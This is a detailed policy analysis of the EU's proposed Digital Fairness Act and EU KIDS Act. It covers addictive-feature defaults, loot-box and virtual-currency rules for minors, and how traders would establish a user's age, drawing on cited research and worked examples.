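Industry's main argument is that the EU already has enough rules. In the consultation, some businesses said that existing laws, including the DSA, the UCPD and data protection law, provide a high level of protection. After the proposal appeared, the retail associations Ecommerce Europe, EuroCommerce and Independent Retail Europe called on lawmakers to focus on enforcement and genuine gaps and to spare compliant businesses new burdens. SMEunited, which represents small businesses, says overlapping requirements create legal uncertainty and compliance costs. In Parliament, Dóra Dávid of the centre-right EPP has warned that adding new rules to adequate ones could hinder innovation and confuse consumers.

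The argument is strongest for the largest platforms, as the Commission's DSA case against TikTok shows. It is weaker for a streaming service or a fitness app outside the DSA's platform rules, where an authority would have to build its case on the UCPD's general clauses. Domínguez de Olazábal similarly argues that dark patterns have spread even though existing law often prohibits them, because regulators must prove unfairness through complex assessments.

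The objection about cost is more relevant to the choice of default. Companies would have to build a switch whether the features started on or off, so the engineering would cost about the same. Having them off by default would lose companies more viewing and advertising. This would mainly affect companies that earn money from attention. A shoe shop whose product page scrolls endlessly would lose hardly any revenue.

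### The cookie-banner comparison

Domínguez de Olazábal adds a political risk to van Sparrentak's fear of a new cookie banner. In her account, companies made cookie consent hard to get through, people blamed the law for their frustration, and this became an argument for weakening privacy rules.

The comparison with cookie banners fits opt-in better than opt-out. EU law bars websites from placing tracking cookies until the visitor agrees, so companies show banners to get that agreement. Every service that earns money from autoplay would have a similar reason to ask under an opt-in rule, but companies would have no commercial reason to ask under Article 17 because autoplay would already be on. They could still show prompts under Article 17 if they read Virkkunen's demand for a "very visible" option as a reason to show a menu at the start.

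The DFA's ban on nagging would limit this risk under either rule, since a service could not keep asking a user who had said no. An app with user accounts can also save the answer and apply it on every device.

Research on cookie banners gives some idea of how people would respond to features that are off by default. In *(Un)informed Consent*, Utz, Degeling, Fahl and colleagues (2019) varied the cookie notices on a German website in experiments with more than 80,000 visitors. They concluded that fewer than 0.1% would actively agree to third-party cookies under a notice that respected privacy by default. The rate for autoplay would surely be higher because, unlike a tracking cookie, autoplay does something users can see and may like.

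The design of the opt-in request also matters. *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens et al., 2020) reports a field experiment with 40 people in which removing the refusal button from a banner's first page raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. An opt-in with a large "yes" and a hidden "no" could therefore work much like an opt-out. The bans on dark patterns and circumvention would matter as much under an opt-in rule as under the Commission's.

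### What experiments show about defaults and features

People tend to keep the setting they are given. *When and Why Defaults Influence Decisions* (Jachimowicz et al., 2019) combined 58 studies with 73,675 participants on topics such as pensions, organ donation and consumer purchases. On average, making an option the default raised its uptake by 0.68 standard deviations. An effect of that size means that if half of people would opt in to something, about three-quarters would have it if they had to opt out. The effect varied widely between studies and tended to be larger in consumer decisions.

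Published averages of this kind are probably too high, because journals prefer positive results. *No Evidence for Nudging after Adjusting for Publication Bias* (Maier, Bartoš, Stanley and colleagues, 2022) corrected for this in a wider set of studies on "nudges", which include defaults, reminders and other changes to how choices are presented. After the correction, it found no evidence that nudges work on average. But the interventions were very different, and the results varied so much that some nudges may well work.

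A strong default still achieves little if the feature has little effect on use. The most direct evidence on autoplay comes from *An Experimental Study of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay on Watching Behaviors* (Schaffner, Ulloa, Sahni and colleagues, 2025), a study of 76 Netflix users in the United States. Participants who turned autoplay off watched roughly 20 minutes less a day and had shorter sessions. Participants disagreed about whether autoplay does more harm than good. Because the sample was small, the true effect could be much smaller or larger, and the study can't show whether viewers were glad of the time they saved.

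*Beyond the Buzz* (Dekker, Baumgartner, Sumter and colleagues, 2024) found no reduction in how long people used their phones or how often they checked them when they disabled notifications for a week. People may check their phones out of habit, or because they worry about missing something when the phone is silent. Turning off notifications might therefore reduce interruptions without saving much time.

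A study of time limits offers some evidence on whether adults would use a switch. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022), in *Digital Addiction*, recruited about 2,000 American adults with Android phones and let some of them set daily time limits for their own apps, without paying them to do so. Over twelve weeks, access to the limits cut their use of social media, browsers and YouTube by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. Many people evidently wanted to use their phones less and did so when they had a good tool.

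This supports the Commission's belief that adults can make use of a choice. But the participants had volunteered for a study of phone use, and the researchers had given them the tool. Ordinary users would have to notice the switch and decide to use it, on a service that earns money when they don't.

TikTok's own test produced a much smaller effect. The company set a default 60-minute daily limit for teenagers, who could dismiss it by entering a code. NPR reported in October 2024, citing documents from a lawsuit by the state of Kentucky, that the limit had reduced teenagers' average use from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107. The default determined when a prompt appeared but did not change the feed. A rule that switched off the feed's endless scrolling would intervene more directly, but the test suggests that a protection can be on by default and still have little effect.

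The experiments suggest that turning features off by default would likely reduce viewing more than providing an off switch, at least for autoplay. They do not show which rule would leave people better off, because none assigned some users to Article 17's rule and others to its opposite, then compared their satisfaction months later. A large streaming service could run that trial, and lawmakers could ask for the results of any similar tests companies have already run.

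### Whether heavy use is addiction

The word "addictive" implies a medical claim that researchers dispute. The World Health Organization recognises one such disorder involving digital products, gaming disorder. Its signs are losing control over gaming, giving it priority over other interests and daily activities, and continuing despite harm, normally for at least twelve months. Long hours of play alone are not enough for a diagnosis. The organisation has no separate diagnosis for social media or streaming.

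Some specialists think the category should be wider. Brand, Rumpf, Demetrovics and colleagues (2022) proposed criteria for adding further addictive behaviours to the organisation's classification and argued that problematic use of social networks could meet them. Others fear that researchers take questionnaires written for drug addiction and apply them to ordinary pastimes. Billieux, Schimmenti, Khazaal and colleagues (2015) put this objection in the title of their paper, *Are We Overpathologizing Everyday Life?*

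Asking users whether they are addicted does not resolve the disagreement. In *Overestimates of Social Media Addiction Are Common but Costly* (2025), Anderson and Wood surveyed 380 American Instagram users. About 18% thought they were at least somewhat addicted, but only 2% reported symptoms suggesting a risk of addiction. In a separate experiment, prompting users to think of their use as an addiction made them feel less in control of it. Anderson and Wood see most heavy use as habit, repeated in familiar situations without much thought.

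A good deal of social media use falls short of addiction but is still more than people want. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song estimated from an experiment that self-control problems account for 31% of social media use. On that estimate, almost a third of use would remain a problem if a rule changed nothing, but an indiscriminate reduction would mostly remove time that people wanted to spend.

The default matters most for habitual users. Someone who keeps watching because the next episode starts automatically may stop if autoplay is off, and may not miss it. A person with a severe compulsion is more likely to turn the feature back on, so neither rule would help them much without other support.

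### Different defaults for different features

Lawmakers could set different defaults for different features. *Towards an EU Consumer Law Fit for the Digital Age* (2026), a report by the Brussels think tank CERRE, recommends rules that reflect the level of risk and preserve the benefits for people who use services responsibly. It favours more user controls and suggests considering settings that are "safe by default".

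Autoplay is a better candidate than streaks for being off by default. It starts the next episode for people who have not decided to continue, and there is some experimental evidence that it lengthens viewing. Viewers who miss it will notice at the end of the first episode and can turn it on with one tap. People who have never seen a streak are less likely to miss it, and streaks are often valuable because they help people do something they chose to do. A service could ask new users once, after a few days of practice, whether they want to keep a streak. By then they would know what the app is for but would not yet have a long streak to lose.

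## Which features minors could not be offered

The DFA would prohibit some features for minors altogether, while those in the dispute over defaults would stay lawful. A business could not sell minors loot boxes or paid advantages in a game, and could sell them virtual currency only if a parent agreed. Other rules would limit advertising, personalised prices and influencer marketing. Most of these duties would apply if a product is directed at minors or the trader knows with reasonable certainty that a user is under 18. Stanciuc expects games to be affected most, since many free games earn their money from what the European Commission calls "spending-maximising practices".

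### Virtual currencies

Many free games sell coins or gems for real money and then price everything in them. Players lose track of what they spend and often have to buy more coins than they need. *Life inside a video game* (Lo and Mora, 2026), written for the consumer group BEUC, gives the example of an imaginary suit of armour that costs 130 gold coins. The game sells 45 coins for €5 or 120 for €10, so the player has to spend €15 and has 35 coins left over. A sword costs 105 gold coins plus 2,500 silver ones. Each gold coin buys 100 silver coins, so the sword also costs 130 gold coins in total, but few players would work this out in the middle of a game.

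Article 14 of the DFA would require traders to show the real-money value of anything priced in a currency that users buy. According to *EU Digital Fairness Act and Games* (Petrov, 2026), this duty would apply to players of every age but would not cover loyalty points.

The rule for minors is stricter. If a product is directed at minors, or the trader knows that minors use it, paid currency would have to be off by default for them, and only a parent or guardian could turn it on. Parental approval would not lift the bans on loot boxes and paid advantages.

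Petrov relays an open question from the trade site GamesIndustry.biz about whether disabling a currency would stop only new purchases or also stop players from spending coins they already have. If it also blocked spending, a twelve-year-old with 600 coins that somebody had already paid for could not use them until a parent acted.

### Turning coins into euros

Suppose a free fishing game, popular with children, sells 1,000 coins for €10. At one cent per coin, a hat priced at 350 coins would carry a €3.50 label. The game also sells 2,800 coins for €20, or about 0.71 cents per coin, so the same hat costs a player who buys that pack €2.50.

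No single label can be exact for both players. Someone who buys both packs gets 3,800 coins for €30, so the hat costs about €2.76. Coins won in a fishing contest cost nothing. Once the coins are in one balance, nobody can tell which ones paid for the hat. That is presumably why Article 14 would accept an estimated value, as the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog notes.

Petrov reports that traders would base the estimate on the full price paid for the currency, without bulk bonuses or promotions. If the €20 pack counts as 2,000 coins plus a bonus of 800, the bonus is ignored and the hat's label shows €3.50 for everyone, which overstates the cost for people who buy in bulk. Overstating the cost is safer than understating it, because a price that looks too low encourages spending. But the trader could advertise the large pack as a way to get a €3.50 hat for €2.50.

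A label also doesn't prevent leftover coins. If 1,000 coins is the smallest pack, a player who wants the hat must still pay €10. In March 2025, national consumer authorities published non-binding principles under which games should not force players to buy more currency than they need. Lo and Mora wanted the DFA to contain binding rules that went further, and BEUC had called in March 2026 for a complete ban on premium currencies.

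### Loot boxes and paid advantages

The proposal's term for loot boxes is paid "variable reward systems". Evans (2026), in *EU Digital Fairness Act would tighten rules on loot boxes*, defines loot boxes as virtual items offering random rewards and confirms that Article 15 would regulate them. Petrov says the term also covers prize wheels and card packs, such as those in the football game *EA Sports FC*. Adults could still buy them, but the game would have to show which types of item a box can contain and the odds of each, and let players switch the whole system off. Evans also mentions spending limits.

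Under the leaked draft, companies "shall not offer paid-for variable reward systems to minors", as quoted in Mobilegamer.biz's *EU’s draft Digital Fairness Act takes aim at loot boxes, virtual currencies* (2026). Mobilegamer.biz's *Supercell and King bosses warn EU’s Digital Fairness Act could hurt players* (2026) reports that the published proposal largely matches that draft.

The ban covers only paid rewards, so the fishing game could keep a treasure chest that players earn by catching fish. A chest that costs 350 coins is harder to classify if players can either buy coins or win them. Treating it as free would make the ban easy to avoid, since a developer could hand out a few coins a day and claim that children had earned every chest.

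Under Article 15, the ban would apply if players pay and chance decides what they get, whether or not the loot box counts as gambling. National authorities and courts have disagreed on whether loot boxes are gambling. Belgium's gambling regulator decided in 2018 that paid loot boxes were illegal games of chance. In the Netherlands, the highest administrative court overturned a €10 million penalty against Electronic Arts in 2022 because it regarded the card packs as part of a larger game of skill.

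Social networks, video-sharing platforms, AI companions and general chatbots would be exempt from the loot-box ban, because the EU KIDS Act would cover them. If a companion app sold mystery outfits for its character, for example, an authority would apply that law instead. The exemption avoids two sets of rules for the same feature, but it makes the protection of children on these services depend on another proposal. If the EU KIDS Act failed, Parliament and the Council would have to delete the exemption to avoid a gap. The ban would still apply to online games, although the EU KIDS Act would cover them too.

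Article 16 would ban "pay-to-progress and pay-to-win mechanisms" for minors. The article number comes from the leaked draft, but it is almost certainly still right because the neighbouring articles kept their numbers in the published text. In the fishing game, a paid rod that catches bigger fish than any free one would be pay-to-win because it gives the buyer an advantage over other players. Paying to skip a 24-hour boat repair would be pay-to-progress. The hat could stay because it changes only how a player looks.

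Other purchases would be harder to classify. A new lake with twenty extra levels, sold for €5, resembles the expansions that children have bought for decades. But if the free part of the game ends in a level that almost nobody can pass, the same purchase looks more like a fee for getting past that level. Petrov says the ban includes paid ways past "artificial difficulty walls", so courts would have to decide when difficulty is artificial.

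The magazine *Game Developer*, which Petrov cites, points out that the proposal does not explain how a game with both adult and teenage players should treat purchases needed to progress. A studio that stopped selling the better rod only to minors would leave them competing against adults who can still buy it. To avoid this, the studio could separate players by age or stop selling the rod to anyone.

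### Advertising, prices and influencers

The other rules for minors also apply outside games. Article 12 would prohibit a trader from targeting advertisements by profiling, which means automatically using personal data to assess someone's interests or behaviour, when it knows with reasonable certainty that the person is a minor. Advertisements that match the content would remain lawful, so the fishing game could show every player the same advertisement for fishing rods. The article exempts online platforms already covered by the DSA's bans on such advertising, so in practice it would affect other traders, such as a shop that sells only its own goods.

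Personalised pricing means charging people different prices according to what a trader knows about them. Article 13 would ban it for minors only if the price is based on profiling, the trader knows with reasonable certainty that the customer is a minor or otherwise vulnerable, and the practice is "reasonably likely to cause harm".

Game studios have plenty of data for this purpose. *Feedback to EU Commission Digital Fairness Act* (2025), a submission to the Commission, describes how studios use telemetry, or data collected remotely, to monitor players' behaviour. If telemetry showed that a fourteen-year-old usually buys something after losing three matches, the game could raise its prices at that moment. That price rise would probably count as harmful, whereas a discount for school pupils probably would not.

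Minors would not have to meet the vulnerability test in Article 5(3), because Article 13 names them separately. For adults, Article 13 would depend on that test, which includes a clause on grave misfortunes and circumstances. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog traces this clause to the rules on aggressive practices. Under those rules, it describes a misfortune or circumstance that a trader exploits in a particular case, as when an undertaker presses a new widow to buy an expensive coffin. In Article 5(3), it would help define who is vulnerable, so a travel site that raised its fares for someone it knew was flying to a funeral might breach Article 13.

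Neither article would require traders to process extra personal data to find out whether a customer is a minor or vulnerable. According to the blog, the two prohibitions are narrower than the headlines suggest.

Article 11(3) restricts influencers, whom the DFA defines as traders who use their popularity with an audience to promote products in exchange for payment. They could not directly urge minors to buy something or to pester their parents for it. They also could not present a product as suitable for minors when it isn't, or hide the commercial purpose of a post, particularly where minors make the content or appear in it. These duties concern what the influencer says and shows, so they are easier to apply without identifying individual viewers. A streamer could still promote the fishing game to thirteen-year-olds in a video clearly labelled as an advertisement. Under Article 11(6), the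 studio that pays the streamer would have to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that he follows the rules.

If the fishing game is directed at minors and its studio knows which players are under 18, the rules would apply roughly as follows.

| Feature | Adults | Minors |
|---|---|---|
| Coins sold for money | Available | Off until a parent or guardian approves |
| Hat for 350 coins | Available, with its value in euros | The same, once a parent has approved coins |
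| Mystery chest for 350 coins | Available, with the odds shown and an off switch | Must go |
| Chest earned only by catching fish | Available | Available under Article 15 |
| Paid rod that catches bigger fish | Available | Must go |
| Payment to skip the boat repair | Available | Must go |
| Advertisements targeted by profiling | Available, but not with sensitive data such as health or religion | Must go |
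| Higher prices after a losing streak | Unlawful if likely to harm a player known to be vulnerable | Unlawful if likely to cause harm |

### The evidence on loot boxes

The case for treating loot boxes more strictly than items sold directly, such as hats, rests largely on their link with gambling problems. Zendle and Cairns (2018) surveyed 7,422 players for *Video Game Loot Boxes Are Linked to Problem Gambling* and found that those with more severe gambling problems spent more on loot boxes. The link with other in-game purchases was much weaker, which suggests that chance matters. Garea, Drummond, Sauer and colleagues (2021) combined the available studies and estimated a correlation of about 0.26. This means loot-box spending is associated with about 7% of the variation in problem gambling scores, so most heavy buyers need not have a gambling problem.

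Most of these studies questioned adults. In *Adolescents and Loot Boxes* (2019), Zendle, Meyer and Over surveyed 1,155 players aged 16 to 18 and found a stronger link than earlier research had found in adults. There is much less evidence about younger children.

A survey taken at one moment cannot show whether loot boxes lead people to gamble or people who already gamble are drawn to loot boxes. Zendle and Cairns considered both possibilities troubling, because in the second case companies profit from people with a gambling problem. Brooks and Clark (2023), in *The Gamblers of the Future?*, followed 415 young adults who did not gamble at the start. Those who had spent more on loot boxes were more likely to have begun gambling six months later. This is better evidence that loot boxes lead to gambling, but an appetite for risk could still explain both the spending and the gambling.

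Close, Spicer, Nicklin and colleagues (2021) pooled data on 7,767 loot box buyers and found that the top 5% of spenders produced about half of the revenue. Roughly a third of that group had gambling problems. Minors' spending is harder to measure, because children often pay with a parent's card and surveys depend on what they remember. For *Gaming the System* (2019), the Children's Commissioner for England spoke to 29 children aged 10 to 16, some of whom felt they had lost control of their spending. Interviews with so few children cannot show how common this is, but the companies' purchase records could.

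None of this proves that a typical child who opens a loot box comes to harm. The ban is easier to justify as a precaution, because it would take little away from children. A game that sells hats through loot boxes could sell them directly instead, and children would lose only the excitement of not knowing which hat they would get.

Belgium's ban on loot boxes did not work in practice. In *Breaking Ban*, Xiao (2023) examined the 100 highest-grossing iPhone games there in 2022, four years after the regulator's decision, and found that 82 still made money from random rewards. The share was about the same among games rated suitable for children aged 12 and over. Some well-known companies had removed their loot boxes, and Xiao warned that games from less scrupulous companies could take their place while parents believed their children were protected.

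Rules requiring games to disclose loot box odds have also had mixed results. *What Are the Odds?* (Xiao, Henderson and Newall, 2023) found that 64% of popular iPhone games with loot boxes disclosed the odds in the UK, where industry rules required it, compared with about 96% in China, where the law did. The comparison favours a legal duty over a voluntary one, though the Belgian case shows that a legal duty achieves little if nobody enforces it.

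### The games industry's objections

Video Games Europe and the European Games Developer Federation (EGDF) rejected the proposal on the day it appeared. In a joint statement quoted in Mobilegamer.biz's *Unworkable, unjustified and disproportionate* (2026), they predicted fewer games for European players and a serious loss of competitiveness. They also said the DFA "would undermine the protections that already work", by which they meant age ratings, parental controls and spending tools.

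Much of the concern is about revenue. In-game currencies are central to free-to-play mobile games. EGDF's *Commission’s Consumer Protection Plans Threaten the Games Industry* calls these games the foundation of the European mobile industry's success. Todd Green, president of King, warned of "dramatic consequences" for Europe's more than 1,000 mobile studios. Ilkka Paananen, who runs Supercell, had said in 2025 that tighter rules on currencies could "deliver a critical blow" to the business.

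A studio's losses would depend on how much of its income comes from minors, since adults could still buy coins, loot boxes and better rods. A studio that makes most of its money from adults would lose little, unless it ran one version for everyone. *Game Developer* expects that some publishers may not keep a separate European version, so the changes could also reach players elsewhere. A studio that depends on children's purchases would lose more, but the Commission is also most concerned about those purchases.

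The argument about existing protections is weaker for virtual currencies, because Article 14 would itself rely on parental control. It would change the default so that parents who have never opened the settings are protected too. The two trade groups have a stronger case on loot boxes, because parents could not allow them even if they thought their seventeen-year-old could handle a card pack.

The German games industry association, game, objects in a press release that the DFA would set the same bans for six-year-olds and seventeen-year-olds and regulate games twice. Gambling laws also commonly set a single age limit of 18, which is a reasonable precedent for loot boxes but a less convincing one for paying to shorten a boat repair in a game. Lawmakers could let parents approve purchases like the boat repair for older teenagers. The complaint about double regulation has some merit too, because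 games would have to follow both the DFA's bans and the EU KIDS Act.

Video Games Europe and EGDF believe that, in practice, the DFA would treat every game rated below 18 under PEGI, the European rating system, as directed at children. Petrov points out that this would clash with PEGI's own rules. Since June 2026, PEGI has given games with paid random items a rating of at least 16, which is why *EA Sports FC* moved up from 3. On the industry's reading, the game could not sell card packs even to adults unless it was rated 18. But Petrov also reports that a rating would count as evidence of whom a game targets. Other evidence could outweigh it, so the result he describes is a risk that clearer drafting could remove.

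Consumer groups and some governments want strict rules. *DFA*, a round-up of reactions (Steininger, 2026), reports both the executives' objections and praise from consumer protection groups. Agence Europe's *Spain wants “clear safeguards” for minors in future Digital Fairness Act* reports that the Spanish government had asked in June for limits on loot boxes and pay-to-win in games. BEUC had wanted both banned for adults as well, which goes further than the Commission's proposal.

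## Working out whether a user is a minor

Most of the DFA's rules on minors would bind a trader only if its product is "directed at minors" or if the trader is aware "with reasonable certainty" that minors use the product or that a particular customer is a minor. A cartoon game advertised on a children's television channel is directed at minors even if the studio knows nothing about the players. A bookshop is not directed at minors, but it may know from an account that a customer is fourteen.

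Some of the rules use only one of the two tests. Article 12 on advertising and Article 13 on prices depend on what the trader knows about the individual consumer, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog. Article 14 on virtual currencies depends on the product and its users. Petrov reports that the rules on loot boxes and paid advantages would apply if either the game is directed at minors or the trader is reasonably certain that the player is a minor.

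| Rule | When it would apply |
|---|---|
| Virtual currency off by default for minors (Article 14) | The product is directed at minors, or the trader knows that minors use it |
| No paid loot boxes or paid advantages for minors (Articles 15 and 16) | The game is directed at minors, or the trader knows with reasonable certainty that the player is a minor |
| No advertising to minors based on profiling (Article 12) | The trader knows with reasonable certainty that the consumer is a minor |
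| No harmful personalised prices for minors (Article 13) | The trader knows with reasonable certainty that the consumer is a minor |
| No influencer posts that urge minors to buy (Article 11(3)) | The post contains such an appeal, whatever the trader knows about its viewers |
| Off switch for addictive features (Article 17) | Always, for users of any age |

A shop that sells school bags could therefore profile an anonymous visitor for advertising, even though its products are for children. This makes some sense, because the visitor is often a parent.

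### Evidence about products and people

The proposal relies on objective indicators, so a trader's own opinion of its audience would not be decisive. Two indicators concern the product, namely its age rating and marketing that appeals to children. The rating could be the trader's own, PEGI's or one introduced by the EU KIDS Act. The other two concern the user, and are information in customer accounts and the results of age checks that other laws require.

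A PEGI rating shows whether a game's content is suitable for an age group, not whether the game is meant for that group. A chess program can get the lowest rating, PEGI 3, although few three-year-olds play chess. Yet Mobilegamer.biz reports that, under the recitals of the leaked draft, a game could count as aimed at minors if it is rated as suitable for under-18s. This helps explain the industry's fear that every game rated below 18 would count. The chess program's publisher could answer that the rating is only one indicator and that the program is marketed to adults and played mainly by them.

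Under the same recitals, minors would count as a significant part of a game's audience if they made up at least 25% of its players. Under-18s are about 18% of the EU's population, so a game whose players mirrored the population would fall below that threshold. A game with 26,000 minors among 100,000 players would be above it, even though about three-quarters of its players would be adults. The studio could estimate the share from an anonymous survey, but this would not show which players were minors. Without other information about a player, the studio would still be right to think that player was probably an adult.

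It is harder to say when a trader knows that minors use its product. If only 1% of a game's players are minors, the chance that 1,000 randomly chosen players include none is about 0.004%. The studio behind almost any popular game can therefore be certain that some minors play it. Read literally, Article 14 would cover nearly every game that sells coins.

The article would, however, require the studio to turn the currency off only for minors. A studio that cannot recognise them could turn it off for everyone, or leave it on because it has not identified any player as a minor. For a game with a general audience, it seems better to read the article as allowing the second option, since otherwise the presence of a few unidentified teenagers would limit what every adult could buy. Lawmakers could avoid the problem by limiting the test to products that many minors use, for example by using the 25%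 figure as the threshold.

### No duty to collect more data

Under Articles 12 and 13, traders do not have to process additional personal data to work out whether a consumer is a minor. In EU data protection law, processing includes collecting, storing and using data. A trader would therefore not have to ask for birth dates, buy age data from a broker or keep records that it would otherwise delete.

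This clause is in the articles themselves, so it would bind authorities and courts. An authority could not fine a shop under Article 12 for failing to ask its customers' ages.

Game studios may have weaker protection against having to collect extra personal data. Petrov reports that traders would not need such data to establish whom a game targets, but does not say whether this is in an article or a recital. Mobilegamer.biz reports that the leaked draft's guidance on ratings and audiences is in the recitals. If the limit on data appears only there, studios could rely on it less, because the EU's Court of Justice has long held that recitals have no binding force and cannot override an article. A court could still use the recital to interpret "reasonable certainty". Parliament and the Council could remove the doubt by putting the limit in a single article that applies to all the rules on minors.

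The clause concerns additional data, so a trader that already had a customer's birth date could not ignore that date. The clause also would not stop a trader from asking for ages for its own reasons, although data protection law might.

### Similar tests in the DSA and US law

Much of this wording matches Article 28 of the DSA. Article 28(2) prohibits online platforms from showing a user advertisements based on profiling when they are aware "with reasonable certainty" that the user is a minor. Under Article 28(3), they don't have to process additional personal data to find out. In February 2026, CERRE recommended extending the advertising ban to all online traders, with the same threshold. It also wanted the DFA to refer to the Commission's DSA guidelines for age assurance. The Commission's proposal matches CERRE's advice on advertising but leaves age assurance to the EU KIDS Act.

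The DSA does not define reasonable certainty, so the DFA would extend an undefined standard to many more businesses. The DSA's general duty to protect minors applies more widely, to any platform "accessible to minors", including those not directed at them, such as a mortgage forum whose terms admit sixteen-year-olds.

Article 28 also shows that a clause of this kind does not rule out age checks. The Commission's guidelines recommend that platforms offering pornography or gambling verify users' ages to meet the general duty to protect minors.

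In the United States, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 also combines a test of the service with a test of its knowledge. Services must get a parent's consent before collecting personal data from a child under 13 if they are directed to children or have "actual knowledge" that the user is a child. A birth date entered at registration or a parent's complaint can provide that knowledge, but strong hints may not be enough. Reasonable certainty appears to be a lower threshold, because objective indicators could establish it even if nobody at the company had concluded that the user was a child.

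The US rules also cover services that target children but not as their main audience. These services may ask users their age and apply the children's rules only to those who say they are under 13. A similar provision in the DFA would answer *Game Developer*'s question about games with both adult and teenage players, but it would encourage studios to ask everyone's age.

### The decision in order

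A trader could work through the tests as follows.

1. Check whether the product includes anything the DFA restricts for minors, such as loot boxes or advertising based on profiling. If it does not, users' ages do not matter.
2. Check whether another law applies instead. Online platforms, for example, follow the DSA on advertising to minors.
3. For virtual currencies, loot boxes and paid advantages, decide from ratings, marketing and the audience whether the product is directed at minors. If it is, apply the restrictions to everyone except users whom the trader has good reason to treat as adults.
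4. For every restricted feature, consider what the trader already knows about each user. If the information makes it reasonably certain that someone is a minor, apply the restrictions to that person.
5. If neither test is met, stop there, without collecting more data. Return to the previous step when new information arrives, such as an email from a parent.

### Four cases

A free game about a cartoon otter sells gems and mystery eggs. It has a PEGI 7 rating, and its trailer runs before children's films. Both suggest that the game is directed at minors, so the studio would have to remove the eggs and keep the gems turned off until a parent approved them. The game has no accounts, so the studio cannot tell adults from children. It would have to apply these limits to everyone or find some way to recognise adults.

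Advertising in the otter game is less clear, because Article 12 requires knowledge about the individual. If nearly all the players are under ten, the studio can be reasonably certain that any one of them is a minor, even without an account. If a third are adults, it can argue that it does not know whether a particular player is a minor. It could avoid the question by choosing advertisements that match the game rather than the player.

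An online clothes shop sells only its own goods and asks customers for their birth dates so it can send them birthday vouchers. One customer entered 3 May 2011, which makes her 15 in December 2026. Until 3 May 2029, the shop could not use profiling to target advertisements at her or to set prices likely to harm her. The shop has not verified the date, but an adult has little reason to pretend to be 15. A date that makes a customer 30 is weaker evidence, because a fourteen-year-old might invent it to get round a restriction. The shop could probably still rely on it if nothing else suggested that the customer was a minor.

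The shop did not need the year of birth to send a birthday voucher. The data protection principle of minimisation, which limits companies to the data they need, suggests asking only for the day and month, in which case the shop would not know her age. The shop could therefore lawfully delete years it does not need, even though it would then have fewer duties under the DFA. But if it kept the full birth dates and only hid them from its advertising staff, an authority could invoke Article 29, which prohibits undermining the digital fairness chapter.

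A general news site shows advertisements based on profiling but sells no coins or loot boxes. Reader comments do not normally make it an online platform, because the DSA treats them as an ancillary feature of a newspaper. Article 12 of the DFA would therefore apply. The publisher does not know the ages of its anonymous readers and could keep showing them these advertisements, even though some are teenagers. It would have to treat a subscriber differently if its records showed that she was sixteen.

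The news site's advertising partner may have placed an anonymous reader in a group labelled "13–17". The publisher would not have to obtain that label, but if the partner passed it on, the publisher could hardly deny knowing that the reader was a minor. If the partner used the label to choose advertisements without sharing it, a court might have to decide whether the partner's knowledge counted as the publisher's.

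Finally, a nine-year-old plays a racing game on his father's account, which lists a 1984 birth date and a credit card. If the game is meant for adults, all the evidence points to an adult, and the studio could keep offering loot boxes. That would change if the father asked for a refund of the €80 his son had spent on them. The studio would then know that a minor had used the account, but not who was playing at a given time. The safe response would be to turn off loot boxes for the whole account, and a separate profile for the boy would let his father keep them.

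If the racing game were directed at children, the indicators would conflict, because the product would point to a minor and the account to an adult. The father's birth date would then be weaker evidence, since parents often let young children use their accounts. In 2014 Apple agreed to refund at least $32.5 million to settle a US complaint about purchases that children had made in apps without their parents' consent.

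### When an estimated age is certain enough

Some companies estimate users' ages from their behaviour, which raises the question of how accurate an estimate must be to give reasonable certainty. Suppose 18% of a service's users are minors, and a model flags 90% of them as minors, along with 10% of adults. Among 1,000 users, it would flag 162 minors and 82 adults, so only about two-thirds of flagged users would be minors.

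A stricter setting might flag 60% of minors and 1% of adults. It would flag 108 minors and about eight adults, so 93% of the users it flagged would be minors, but it would miss 72 minors. A two-in-three chance that a user is a minor hardly amounts to reasonable certainty, while a 93% chance plausibly does. Lawmakers have not specified a threshold between the two.

An estimated age is new personal data, so under Articles 12 and 13 a trader would not have to build a model to estimate it. But a company that already sold advertisers access to "teenagers" would find it hard to claim that it did not know which of its users were teenagers.

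### Reusing data collected for another purpose

The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main data protection law, normally lets a company reuse personal data only for a purpose compatible with the original one. The company must consider how closely the purposes are linked, the context in which it collected the data, how sensitive the data are, how the new use would affect the person and which safeguards apply. The clothes shop could probably use a birth date from its voucher scheme to stop profiling a fifteen-year-old, because the date is not especially sensitive and the new use protects her. The DSA's recitals support this view by stating that a platform may know some of its users are minors because it already processes data about their ages for other purposes.

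A company would find it harder to justify searching all the data it holds. An airline might find clues to passengers' ages in medical requests, but data protection law gives health data special protection. Scanning every complaint for mentions of school would also mean examining many adults' messages. The airline could argue that the DFA does not require such a search, but the clause on additional data does not clearly settle this, because the airline already has the messages.

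Age checks under other laws may also fail to show whether a user is a minor. If a video-sharing platform checks only whether a user has reached 15, the minimum age proposed in the EU KIDS Act, the result would identify younger users as minors but would not distinguish 15- to 17-year-olds from adults. The law that requires the check may also forbid the company to use the result for anything else. The DFA would then need an express exception before a trader could rely on it.

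## How the EU KIDS Act would check ages

The EU KIDS Act would provide most of the age checks that traders could use under the DFA. The European Commission's *Proposal for EU KIDS Act*, dated 17 September 2026, gives two reasons for the law: some social networks and video-sharing platforms put minors at risk, and diverging national age limits obstruct the single market. According to the Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on EU KIDS Act*, parents, children, teachers and platforms could comment until 26 November.

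### Services and age limits

Dreyer counts seven categories of service because he lists online games and gaming platforms separately. He adds that makers of operating systems would have a few duties. A provider's location would not matter as long as people in the EU can use the service. Non-profit encyclopedias, educational and scientific repositories, open-source platforms and public authorities' services would be exempt. Messaging services would also fall outside the law, which Dreyer finds remarkable because strangers often approach minors on them.

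The minimum age of 15 would apply only to accounts on social networks and video-sharing platforms that pose a risk to minors. A service would count as risky if, for example, it lets users contact strangers or livestream to an open audience, recommends content based on profiling, or encourages heavy use. Every large platform does at least one of these things. The Commission could add to the list by delegated act.

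Small services would not be exempt. In *EU-Kommission will Netz mit Alterskontrollen zupflastern*, an analysis of a draft that leaked the day before publication, Meineck (2026) warns that the definition of a social network could include small forums. A knitting forum whose members can message strangers might then have to check the age of everyone who joins.

| Age | Social networks | Video-sharing platforms |
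|---|---|---|
| Under 13 | No account | No account of their own; from age 3, restricted access through a parent's account on services designed for young children, for up to an hour a day |
| 13 and 14 | A "mini account" that a parent sets up, for up to an hour a day | The same |
| 15 to 17 | Their own account, with protections for minors | The same |
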